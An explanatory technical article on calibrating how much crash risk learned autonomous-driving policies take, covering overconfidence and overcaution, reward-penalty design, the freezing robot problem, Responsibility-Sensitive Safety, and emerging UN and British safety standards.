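# Calibrating how much risk a learned driving policy takes

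## What does it mean for a driving policy to be too bold or too cautious?

A driving policy is the function that maps what an automated car senses to a planned path or a control command. Engineers once wrote most of this function by hand, as rules and cost formulas. A learned driving policy is a neural network that learns the function from data, along with a level of risk that perhaps nobody chose. If the policy is too bold, the car turns into gaps that are too short. If it is too cautious, the car brakes for harmless objects, waits at junctions when a competent driver would go, and leaves the drivers behind to work around it. Calibrating a policy means adjusting it so that the risk the car actually takes matches a level stated in advance.

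### How developers train and test a policy

Many recent policies are end-to-end: one network takes in camera images, navigation commands and the car's own state, and outputs the car's path for the next few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual two stages of training. The first is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving by minimising the average difference between its output and what the human driver did. The trained network drives competently in ordinary conditions, but small errors compound once the car acts on its own output. A slight drift from the lane centre changes the next camera image, the drift grows, and the recordings contain few examples of recovery. The training loss also measures only distance from the human's path, so two plans can score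 the same even if one involves needless hard braking.

Fine-tuning is further training of a policy that has already learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy produces many trial drives or plans, each receives a numerical reward, and training increases the return, the total reward over a drive or part of one. Preference learning uses people's comparisons or ratings of behaviours, though some developers generate the comparisons with software. Given a better and a worse plan for the same scene, training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Both methods often include a penalty for moving far from the imitation-trained policy, so fine-tuning starts from the caution or boldness that the policy learned by imitation.

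Policies can be tested open-loop, by scoring a plan against a recording, or closed-loop, by letting the policy drive so that its actions affect what happens next. Two scores are common in this literature. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), from the NAVSIM benchmark, combines collisions, road compliance, time to collision, comfort and progress. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) measures how closely a plan matches trajectories that people have rated. Yang and colleagues class the first version of NAVSIM as essentially open-loop because the policy plans once and the surrounding traffic does not react. It therefore cannot measure how a hesitant car affects the drivers behind it.

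### Excess risk and excess caution

A driving policy is too bold or too cautious only relative to a target level of risk, and how to choose that target is a separate question. Excess risk means driving more boldly than the target level, and excess caution means driving more timidly, whatever the cause. Calibrated caution means that the policy's actual risk matches the target in rare situations as well as on average. A match on average is not enough, because a policy can be slightly timid at thousands of ordinary junctions and reckless at the one with a hidden cyclist, and still have the right average.

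Crash counts can show that a driving policy is too bold, but not that it is too cautious. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 120 runs behind a vehicle that pulled away, cruised and braked to a stop. The system had no collisions and passed. The assessment also grades driving from ultra-conservative to aggressive, and three measures fell in the ultra-conservative zone: every cruising headway exceeded 3 seconds, every final stopping gap exceeded 7.4 metres, and the median gap at which braking began was 41 metres. Only the delay in pulling away, with a median of 2 seconds, was close to normal driving.

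Whether this is too cautious depends on the target, and the assessors defined the zones themselves. The stopping gap barely changed with how hard the leading vehicle braked, so the cause may be a fixed margin rather than a response to estimated danger.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong weights

A policy's behaviour in a risky situation depends on how likely it estimates harm to be and how much weight it gives that harm. It can be wrong about either. Overconfidence means underestimating the chance of harm, and underconfidence means overestimating it. Risk attitude is the weight a policy gives to bad outcomes relative to progress, for given probabilities.

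A car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. Completing the turn scores 1, crashing scores −1,000, and waiting scores 0. If the probability of a crash is p, turning has an expected score of (1 − p) − 1,000p, or 1 − 1,001p. The car should turn only if p is below 1/1,001, which is just under 0.001.

| Error | True crash probability | Estimated probability | Loss assigned to a crash | Action | Result at the true values |
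|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger underestimated | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | Goes | Expected value about −4 |
| Danger overestimated | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1,000 | Waits | Forgoes about 0.5 |
| Crash overweighted | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 10,000 | Waits | Forgoes about 0.5 |

When the policy underestimates the danger, going appears to be worth about 0.5 and is really worth 1 − 5.005, or about −4. When it overestimates the danger, the same arithmetic runs the other way: going appears to be worth −4, so the car waits and gives up a turn worth 0.5. When the estimate is right but the loss stands at 10,000, the threshold drops to 1/10,001 and the car again waits. (Boldness can come from weights as well. With a correct estimate of 0.005 and a crash loss of only 100, the car goes.)

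A driving policy may keep a car stopped because it overestimates the danger or because its objective gives too much weight to a crash, and an observer at the roadside can't tell which. Correcting an overestimate of danger takes better perception, better prediction or more data, while correcting the weight on a crash means changing the objective. In RL, the objective is the reward, and Yang and colleagues note that developers usually tune its weights by hand.

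Applying the wrong repair can fix one decision and cause a mistake in another. Suppose a car waits because its policy overestimates the danger, but the developer blames the weights and cuts the crash loss from 1,000 to 100. The threshold rises to 1/101, or about 0.0099. The mistaken estimate of 0.005 is now below the threshold, so the car makes the turn, as it should have before. At the next junction the policy again estimates 0.005, this time correctly, and the car makes that turn too, at an expected value of about −4 on the original scale.

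The direct way to separate the causes is to compare the policy's estimates with what happens. If the estimates are calibrated, one in 200 of the turns given a crash probability of 0.005 will end in a crash. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) apply this kind of check to simulated robot navigation. Their measures include the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none). They note that such checks are routine in statistics and machine learning but uncommon for motion planners.

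A driving policy's risk estimates are hard to check because crashes are rare. Verifying a probability of 0.0005 takes many thousands of turns, most of which will have to be simulated. An end-to-end network may also output a path without a probability. Its estimate of the risk and the weight it gives that risk are then combined in the same parameters, and investigators have to infer both from its behaviour in situations whose danger they already know. Timidity everywhere would suggest that the policy gives risk too much weight, while timidity only in fog or around unfamiliar vehicles would suggest that it overestimates the risk in those situations.

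Estimates also differ in how far training can improve them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as whether an oncoming driver speeds up. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as how an unusual vehicle moves. More data of the right kind reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

In the table, underestimating the danger by a factor of ten causes about eight times as much loss as overestimating it by the same factor. This is because a needless wait loses at most the value of the turn, while the loss from a crash is a thousand times that value. But if a policy makes more than eight needless waits of this kind for every turn it wrongly takes, the waits cause more total loss.

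### Underestimating safety on purpose

Given that asymmetry, a developer might want the estimates to lean towards danger by design. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, examine the idea through a simplified driving problem that they call optimal risk level selection. A classifier gives a probability c that the road ahead is clear, and the car then selects a speed or, more generally, a risk level r. If the road is clear the outcome is a gain of r. If there is an obstacle the outcome is a loss of r^l, where the constant l sets how steeply the cost of an accident grows with speed. The expected outcome is cr − (1 − c)r^l, and the risk level that maximises it is

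r = (c / (l(1 − c)))^(1/(l − 1)).

With l = 2, the best risk level reduces to c / (2(1 − c)). If the road is clear with probability 0.98, the best risk level is 24.5 and the expected outcome is 12.0. An estimate that is 0.01 too low lowers the risk level to 16.2 and the expected outcome to 10.6. An estimate that is 0.01 too high doubles the risk level to 49.5, and the expected outcome drops to −0.5. Allikivi and colleagues plot this comparison over a range of probabilities and show that acting on the low estimate always leaves a positive outcome, whereas overestimating an already high probability leads to extreme losses.

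Standard calibration methods offer little protection here because they aim to be accurate on average, so individual estimates can be too high or too low. In simulations with 50,000 synthetic calibration sets, Allikivi and colleagues found that standard methods overestimated the probability at a randomly chosen point about half the time. Their alternative replaces each estimate with a statistical lower bound. If the road was clear in 999 of 1,000 comparable predictions, their method gives about 0.993 instead of 0.999. Overestimates fell below 1% of cases. The mean outcome also fell, but even the first-percentile outcome, a measure of the bad cases, stayed at or above zero.

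Deliberate underestimation is justified only if the developer accepts that loss in the mean in exchange for better outcomes on the more dangerous roads. Take an estimate of 0.98 where the truth is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.99. Acting on 0.98 gives an average return of 12.0, and acting on a shaded 0.97 gives 10.6, so a developer who cares only about the average has no reason to shade. On the more dangerous roads, however, shading raises the expected return from 5.8 to 7.8. Shading therefore builds a risk attitude into the estimates. The shaded estimate no longer reflects the developer's best judgement of the danger, and anyone who later checks or reuses it has to know about the hidden margin. A developer can seek the same protection without shading the estimates, by changing the weights or by optimising a measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst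 fraction α of outcomes.

The case for shading is strongest where the harm from accidents rises steeply, data are scarce, and the car can adjust gradually, as it can with speed. In a turn across traffic, the car can only go or wait. Allikivi and colleagues compute their bounds from windows of 2,000 outcomes, and even 2,000 clear outcomes in a row give a lower bound of only about 0.9978 on the probability of a clear outcome. In the turning example, that leaves a crash probability of up to 0.0022, more than twice the threshold for going. A car using this bound would therefore never turn, however safe the junction. Under the same formula, the window would have to contain about 4,600 consecutive crash-free turns before the bound was high enough for the car to go.

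### The freezing robot problem

Too much caution can stop a robot altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described this "freezing robot" problem in planners that steer a robot through a crowd. Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless manoeuvres.

A planner that predicts each pedestrian's path separately can be too cautious in a crowd even when its predictions are perfect, as Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Each path occupies some of a fixed floor area, so as the number of people grows, the best remaining route gets worse without limit. Uncertainty adds to the problem because the predictions spread out over time and soon cover the floor. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into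 a long detour when they would have let it through.

People cross such crowds by making room for one another. The planner's estimates are wrong because it treats other people's paths as independent of the robot's own, and better forecasts of each individual will not fix that. The turning car has the same problem. Its policy needs to estimate the chance of a crash given that the car starts to turn, when oncoming drivers may slow down. A policy that assumes they will not slow for the car will overestimate the danger in heavy traffic and may wait indefinitely. Trautman warns, however, that assuming everyone will yield would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. His model predicts the robot's and pedestrians' movements jointly and includes cooperation between them, but it predicts less cooperation as evidence accumulates that a particular person is not giving way.

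Trautman tested the model in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full cooperative model, so leaving cooperation out made the robot less safe as well as less useful. At densities near one person per square metre, the full model performed about as well as human operators steering the robot by remote control. Highly evasive paths have their own dangers, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. The size of the effect may not transfer to roads, since an oncoming car at speed can make far less room than a pedestrian can.

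Freezing, which Trautman and Krause first described in earlier planners, still occurs in newer ones. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that planners trained by RL often freeze in crowded settings. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies worst-case reasoning as a known cause. A planner that guards against every motion within assumed bounds doesn't need accurate predictions as long as those bounds hold, but in a dense crowd it may find no way forward that is safe against all of those motions.

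Serfling and colleagues connect freezing to calibration in planners that reject any path whose predicted collision probability exceeds a limit. They note that in earlier studies of such planners, collisions were often much rarer than the limit allowed, so the robots were more cautious than their settings required. Extreme underconfidence can have the opposite effect, which they call probability dilution. A developer who inflates the uncertainty for safety can therefore make the robot bolder. If a pedestrian is certain to be in the square metre ahead, a path through it has a collision probability near 1. If the pedestrian's possible positions are instead spread evenly over 100 square metres, the probability that the pedestrian is in that square metre falls to 0.01, and a planner with a limit of 0.05 would accept the path.

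Waiting has risks too, although the turning example scored it at 0. If a stationary car has a 0.0005 chance of being hit from behind, with the same loss of 1,000, then waiting is worth −0.5, and the collision risk below which the car should go rises from about 0.0010 to 0.0015. A policy that ignores this danger will wait too often, even if it estimates the risk of the turn perfectly. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) found that rear-end crashes were common among 322 collision reports from California. We would expect this pattern if automated cars stop where other drivers don't anticipate it, but the analysts could not examine the driving software, and crash-type counts don't measure how many of these collisions began with a needless stop.

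## How much crash risk should a driving policy accept?

A developer who trains a driving policy by RL sets a target for crash risk, even if nobody states it. The reward function adds points for a finished trip and subtracts points for a crash, and the ratio between them determines how many finished trips make up for one crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates this ratio for published reward functions and compares the results with the records of human drivers.

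### Finding the crash rate that a reward function accepts

The method compares three drives: the car reaches its destination, the car crashes halfway there, or the car stays parked. Almost anyone would rank success above parking and parking above a crash. If the returns fall in the same order, there is a probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

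where G is the return. If the policy is more likely to crash than this, it scores worse than one that never leaves the kerb. Knox and colleagues point out that people seem to make similar judgements when they refuse to drive in severe weather.

Converting p to kilometres per crash lets us compare it with driving records. At the indifference point, the policy completes p/(1 − p) trips for every trip that ends in a crash, and the crashed trip covers half its route. The distance per crash is therefore (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the trip length.

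Suppose that trips are 10 km long and that success scores 100, parking 0 and a crash −1,000. Driving and parking have the same expected score when 100p = 1,000(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This gives p = 10/11 and a crash probability of 1/11, or ten successful trips per crash. The policy would therefore accept one crash per 105 km (110 km if the crashed trip counts at full length). Someone with this record who commuted 10 km each way would crash about once every working week. A developer who wanted no more than one crash per 500,000 km would have to set the penalty at about 5 million, which requires about 50,000 successful trips per crash.

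| Crash penalty | Crash probability at indifference | Distance per crash | Expected return if 1 trip in 1,000 ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 15 km | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 1/11 | 105 km | 98.9 |
| 10,000 | 1/101 | 1,005 km | 89.9 |
| 100,000 | 1/1,001 | 10,005 km | −0.1 |
| 5,000,000 | 1/50,001 | 500,005 km | −4,900.1 |

The acceptable crash probability also depends on the score for standing still. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that some reward functions subtract points for every time step or for a speed of zero. If such a penalty lowers the parked car's score from 0 to −50, the acceptable crash probability in the example rises from 1/11 to 3/22, and the distance per crash falls from 105 km to 68 km. A developer who adds a penalty to reduce hesitation therefore also raises the acceptable crash risk, unless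 they increase the crash penalty as well, here to 1,550. Abouelazm and colleagues cite an extreme case from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for driving into it.

### What published reward functions accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving and studied ten closely, in most cases writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return from crashing halfway through a trip with the return from staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions favoured a policy that was certain to crash halfway over one that stayed parked, and only two ranked the crash lower. Rewards for progress can produce this ordering. If a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 40 for a crash, a car that crashes after 5 km finishes with 10 points, while a parked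 car has none.

The two reward functions with the right ordering did badly on the indifference test. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 50 to 60, who travel furthest between crashes, and for those aged 16 and 17, who travel the shortest distance. They also roughly estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming 37 times the risk. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, or about 74,000 times as often as 16- and 17-year-olds in general.

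These human figures are only rough bounds on the crash risk American society accepts, since the law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving. The comparison is also loose because police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count, though those could hardly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards should not apply to it.

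The result is strong evidence about the reward weights but weaker evidence about how the trained policies drove. The indifference point is the highest crash rate at which driving still scores better than parking. Training pushes the policy towards the highest return, so where it can avoid a crash with little loss of progress, even a penalty of 1,000 may prevent most crashes. A lenient penalty is harmful where safety and progress conflict, as in a turn across traffic. Knox and colleagues also left discounting out of their calculation, although most of the reviewed projects discounted future rewards during training. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for only 37% of its stated penalty.

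Reward terms other than the crash penalty also affect caution. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits as well as outcomes, a practice known as reward shaping. One rewarded greater distance from other vehicles, which encourages caution whether or not the distance prevents a crash. Another penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

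Few of these weights came from a decision about acceptable risk. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. Trial and error may be why the penalties were so low, since a developer whose car won't move can fix that by cutting the crash penalty.

Abouelazm and colleagues note that a hand-set crash penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other reward and penalty. A fixed penalty is also the same for a scrape at walking pace and a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. One alternative in their review multiplies the penalty by the square of the car's speed plus 0.5, so doubling the speed of a fast-moving car roughly quadruples the penalty.

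Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, which would replace the tuned weights with prices that others can inspect. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a 10 km trip is worth $20 and deaths are the only harm, driving breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. A usable version would also need prices for injuries, passengers' fear and the time other drivers lose behind a hesitant car.

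### What a large crash penalty does to learning

In the table, a policy that crashes on one trip in 1,000 does well under a penalty of 10,000, but under a penalty of 5 million it would do better to stay parked. An untrained policy crashes far more often than that. Knox and colleagues describe how the algorithm can then correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough to drive, and settle on not moving. A car that doesn't move gathers no driving experience, so the policy never becomes safe enough. This excess caution can arise even when danger is estimated and weighted correctly, because the policy drives too badly for driving to be worthwhile.

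Very large penalties also make the training signal erratic. Suppose a policy has reached the target of one crash in about 50,000 trips. About 98% of 1,000-trip batches will contain no crash and have an average return of 100. A single crash lowers a batch's average to −4,900. Most updates therefore carry no direct information about crashes, and an occasional update is dominated by one crash. The policy may then become too cautious in situations that only resemble that crash.

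Knox and colleagues argue against keeping the crash penalty low just so that the policy goes on exploring, because the right weight is part of the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, as developers do when they fine-tune after imitation learning, or raising the penalty in stages. In the example, a policy that crashes on one trip in 100 still gains from driving while the penalty is below 9,900. Once it crashes on only one trip in 1,000, the limit is 99,900. The developer can therefore raise the penalty about tenfold each time the crash rate falls tenfold. If training ends before the penalty reaches 5 million, however, the finished policy will have been trained to accept more crash risk than the developer intended.

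### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, uses neither a crash probability nor a crash penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues describe it as a layer on top of the planner that guards against the worst case when the car follows, moves alongside or yields to others. How cautious it makes the car depends on what its users assume about that worst case. When one car follows another, the minimum gap is

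d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the follower's response time. The follower may accelerate at up to a before it responds, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front may brake as hard as B.

If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 56.5 metres, or 2.8 seconds of travel. If the developer assumes that the following car will brake at b = 6 instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 36.3 metres, or 1.8 seconds. A developer can therefore make the car drive more or less cautiously on the same road, in the same traffic, by changing one assumption.

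The formula rules out a collision with the car in front as long as both cars stay within the assumed limits, but it doesn't give the probability that they will. To estimate a crash rate, a developer would need to know how often drivers brake harder than B and how often a wet road prevents the following car from reaching b. The formula also sets no maximum gap, so a car that stays far behind satisfies it. RSS therefore doesn't determine how much a car should obstruct traffic to be safer. Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading RL method for driving that used RSS in its reward.

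### Standards based on a good human driver

Regulators have mostly chosen a type of driver as their target. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on safety principles for Great Britain, mentions one operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who is never distracted or tired. A developer can put a model of such a driver into a simulated emergency and check whether the model would have braked in time, which gives a clear pass or fail without waiting for thousands of real crashes. The result depends on the model's reaction time, since each extra half second at 20 metres per second adds 10 metres of travel before braking begins. The comparison also starts only once an emergency has developed, so a car that avoids emergencies by driving very slowly would do well on it.

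The new United Nations regulation on automated driving requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vote did not bring the regulation into force, and the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft in a notice of 30 July. It becomes law for the countries that accept it unless more than one-fifth of the parties object during the six-month period that ends at the end of January 2027.

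The regulation leaves the choice of a crash rate to others. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, is meant for countries such as the United States that belong to a separate agreement. The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Read literally, the collision requirement amounts to an infinite crash penalty, and only a car that never moves would be certain to meet it. The text would not bind American manufacturers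 automatically. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country decides whether to adopt all or part of such a regulation into its own law.

Of these standards, the UN regulation deals most directly with needless obstruction. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft covers unreasonable disruption of traffic, and in April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed clearer guidance on it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal. Under the proposed guidance, a car may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. The turning car from the earlier example may therefore wait for a gap, but an authority could call the disruption unreasonable if the car lets many gaps pass that a competent driver would take. The summary gives no limit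 in seconds or missed gaps.

British law uses nearly the same human standard. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is already the legal benchmark for judging people's driving. The government published draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by another law firm, CMS. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects to complete the full legal framework by late 2027.

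The draft requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, but does not require them to be safer. The Department for Transport argues that this is already a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents thought it was unambitious for a machine. Others feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could reduce casualties, and one warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars that seemed too cautious.

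The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out, mainly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. Even for a target of one crash per 500,000 km, a developer would need about 1.5 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, and far more for rarer outcomes such as deaths. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and local police records are not always reliable.

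The draft instead lists behaviours that assessors can check before a vehicle goes on sale, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark based on drivers skilled enough to enter examiner training. An examiner can fault a learner for hesitation as well as recklessness, so such assessments could catch excess caution that crash statistics miss. The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the whole fleet will be as safe as those drivers. That inference is weakest for rare dangers that an assessment may never include, such as the hidden cyclist.

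None of the ten draft principles mentions obstruction or keeping traffic moving. A car that blocks the road might still breach the principle on obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, or the one on behaving predictably. Vehicles will also have to meet the UN regulation at type approval, a separate technical check, so its rule on unreasonable disruption could apply in Britain. Neither the principles nor the regulation specifies how much extra crash risk a car may take to avoid delaying the drivers behind it.

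A developer who wants to train towards the legal standard therefore has to supply the missing numbers. One way would be to estimate how far careful and competent drivers travel between crashes on the same roads, then use the indifference formula to find the smallest crash penalty consistent with that distance. The developer would also need to set a separate penalty for delaying other drivers. Under the tenth British principle, data from human drivers should represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Ordinary traffic recordings don't meet that condition unless someone filters them, and a policy trained to imitate unfiltered recordings also learns from the drivers who fall short of it.

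## Why does learning from human driving produce both kinds of error?

Removing careless drivers from the recordings would not be enough to calibrate a policy's caution. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a network on the same ten hours of driving in the open-source simulator CARLA. The driver was a program that had full knowledge of the simulated town, obeyed the traffic rules and avoided obstacles. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In dense traffic in a new town, one copy often ran into other vehicles. The other crashed less and finished more trips, but it ran out of time more often because it kept stopping when there was no danger.

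The recordings were evidently consistent with both policies. Several separate mechanisms determine which one a system learns, and some of them involve no estimate of danger.

### Recordings contain few crashes

Human drivers usually brake or steer in time, so recordings contain many dangerous moments and very few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines how this affects world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop if the car follows a given path. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted the outcomes of 100 real crashes filmed by dashcams, starting between 2 seconds and half a second before impact. They often generated a future without the collision.

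The models are overconfident because nearly every dangerous situation in their training data ended well, and a planner that relies on them may rate a dangerous path as highly as a safe one. To correct this, the researchers added accident videos to the ordinary driving data. Just over half of the training samples then came from the accident collection. Danger is far rarer on real roads, so this mix could make the model underconfident. The researchers therefore also tested it on 150 clips without collisions and reported a relatively low rate of false alarms. Even a low rate could cause a lot of needless braking in a car that makes thousands of predictions an hour.

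A policy that outputs only a path has no estimate of crash risk to correct. *DriveDPO* (2025) points out that standard imitation losses penalise safe and dangerous departures of the same size from the human's path equally. If the human driver passed a parked lorry with a metre to spare, the loss penalises passing a metre wider as much as hitting the lorry.

### Small errors compound

As a policy's errors compound, the car reaches situations that the recordings do not cover, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Suppose that at each step the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that takes it outside the data, and that it never finds its way back. At ten steps a second, a 20-second drive has 200 steps, and the car spends about 19 of them on unfamiliar ground. In a 40-second drive it spends about 70 of 400. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time spent lost. If the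 policy recovered after a single step, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4. The error rate on the recordings is the same in both cases, which is why *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls a low error on held-out recordings necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. (Comparing the outputs of several networks can reveal some unfamiliar scenes, but it doesn't teach the policy how to drive in them.)

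Some policies do recover after leaving their lane, but in a risky way. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, studied simulated cars that receive target points, which are map locations in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. A model with target points completed 84% of its route on average, against 56% for a version that received only commands such as "turn right". When the researchers forced cars out of their lane, the planned path bent towards the nearest target point and brought them back. If the next point lay beyond a bend, the car steered towards it in the same way and cut the corner into the opposing lane.

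*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports the same habit in a later model of the same family. Once the car had left its route, the model steered toward the target point but predicted a speed that no longer suited the steering.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced some excess risk to demonstrators that have information the policy lacks. The usual demonstrator in CARLA is a program that reads every vehicle's exact position and speed from the simulator, so it can drive safely with thin margins. A camera-based policy copies those margins without the precision that made them safe. The program also brakes for pedestrians the cameras can't detect, so the policy might learn to brake for no visible reason. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the program to what the policy's sensors could detect, slowed it down at night and in heavy rain, and gave it wider margins around oncoming cars in unprotected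 turns. The policy's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones. The program's own score did not change. A human demonstrator may likewise respond to a glance or gesture that the cameras miss, but these experiments used only simulated demonstrators.

### Optimism bias

A model can also take excess risk by treating other drivers' cooperation as if it were under the car's control. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in models that learn from recorded drives to predict situations, actions and rewards as one long sequence, much as a language model predicts text. One such model, Decision Transformer, takes a desired return (total reward) as input and outputs the action most likely to have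 led to it. Another, Trajectory Transformer, generates many possible continuations of the drive and keeps those with the highest predicted return.

Each continuation contains the other drivers' behaviour as well as the car's own, so a search for the best continuation also selects the most obliging drivers. For a model conditioned on return, Bayes' rule gives

P(action | return) ∝ P(return | action) × P(action).

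In the earlier example of a car turning across traffic, only a completed turn scores 1. If the developer asks for a return of 1, the car always turns, whether the chance of a crash is 0.0005 or 0.5. This happens even if the network has learned the odds perfectly, because the planner conditions on success, which amounts to setting the crash probability to zero.

Villaflor and colleagues use an even simpler case. One action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to 6 or 4 with equal probability. The second action is better on average (5 versus 0) and in the worst case (4 versus −10). Both designs choose the first action because only it can produce a 10.

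Their solution trains two models. A policy model generates different ways the car might behave, such as following closely or hanging back, and a world model generates different ways the surroundings might respond. Each has at most 16 settings, so the planner can try all 256 combinations. If R_ij is the predicted return when the car follows behaviour i and the surroundings respond in way j, the planner chooses the behaviour that achieves

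max_i min_j R_ij.

It carries out the first action and then plans again. In the simple case, the worst results are −10 and 4, so it chooses the second action.

Separating the models corrects the mistake about who controls what, but planning for the worst response also adds risk aversion. If the first action were equally likely to lead to 10 or 3, its average of 6.5 would beat the second action's 5, but the worst-case rule would still choose the second because its worst outcome is 4 rather than 3. A developer who wanted the best average could keep the separate models and weight each response by its probability.

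The first test was a toy task in which the car follows another vehicle for ten seconds. Half the time the leading vehicle speeds away, and half the time it brakes hard at the last moment. The car earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The other tests used NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark by Codevilla and colleagues, and a version of the more varied CARLA Leaderboard.

| Method | Toy task: return | Toy task: drives without a crash | NoCrash: successful trips | Leaderboard: driving score | Leaderboard: collisions per km |
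|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 | 4.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target return | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Separate models, worst-case planning | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 | 1.9 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | Not tested | Not tested | 99.0% | 66.5 | 2.1 |

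When Decision Transformer's target in the toy task was the highest return in the data, it crashed every time the leading vehicle braked. When the researchers lowered the target to the average return of the best controller in the data, it stopped crashing but hung back even when the leading vehicle sped away, and its return was 68.9. Changing the target moved the same network from excess risk to excess caution. To choose the right target, a developer would have to know in advance how often other drivers cooperate. The separate models needed no target return and nearly matched the best controller, whose return was 78.6.

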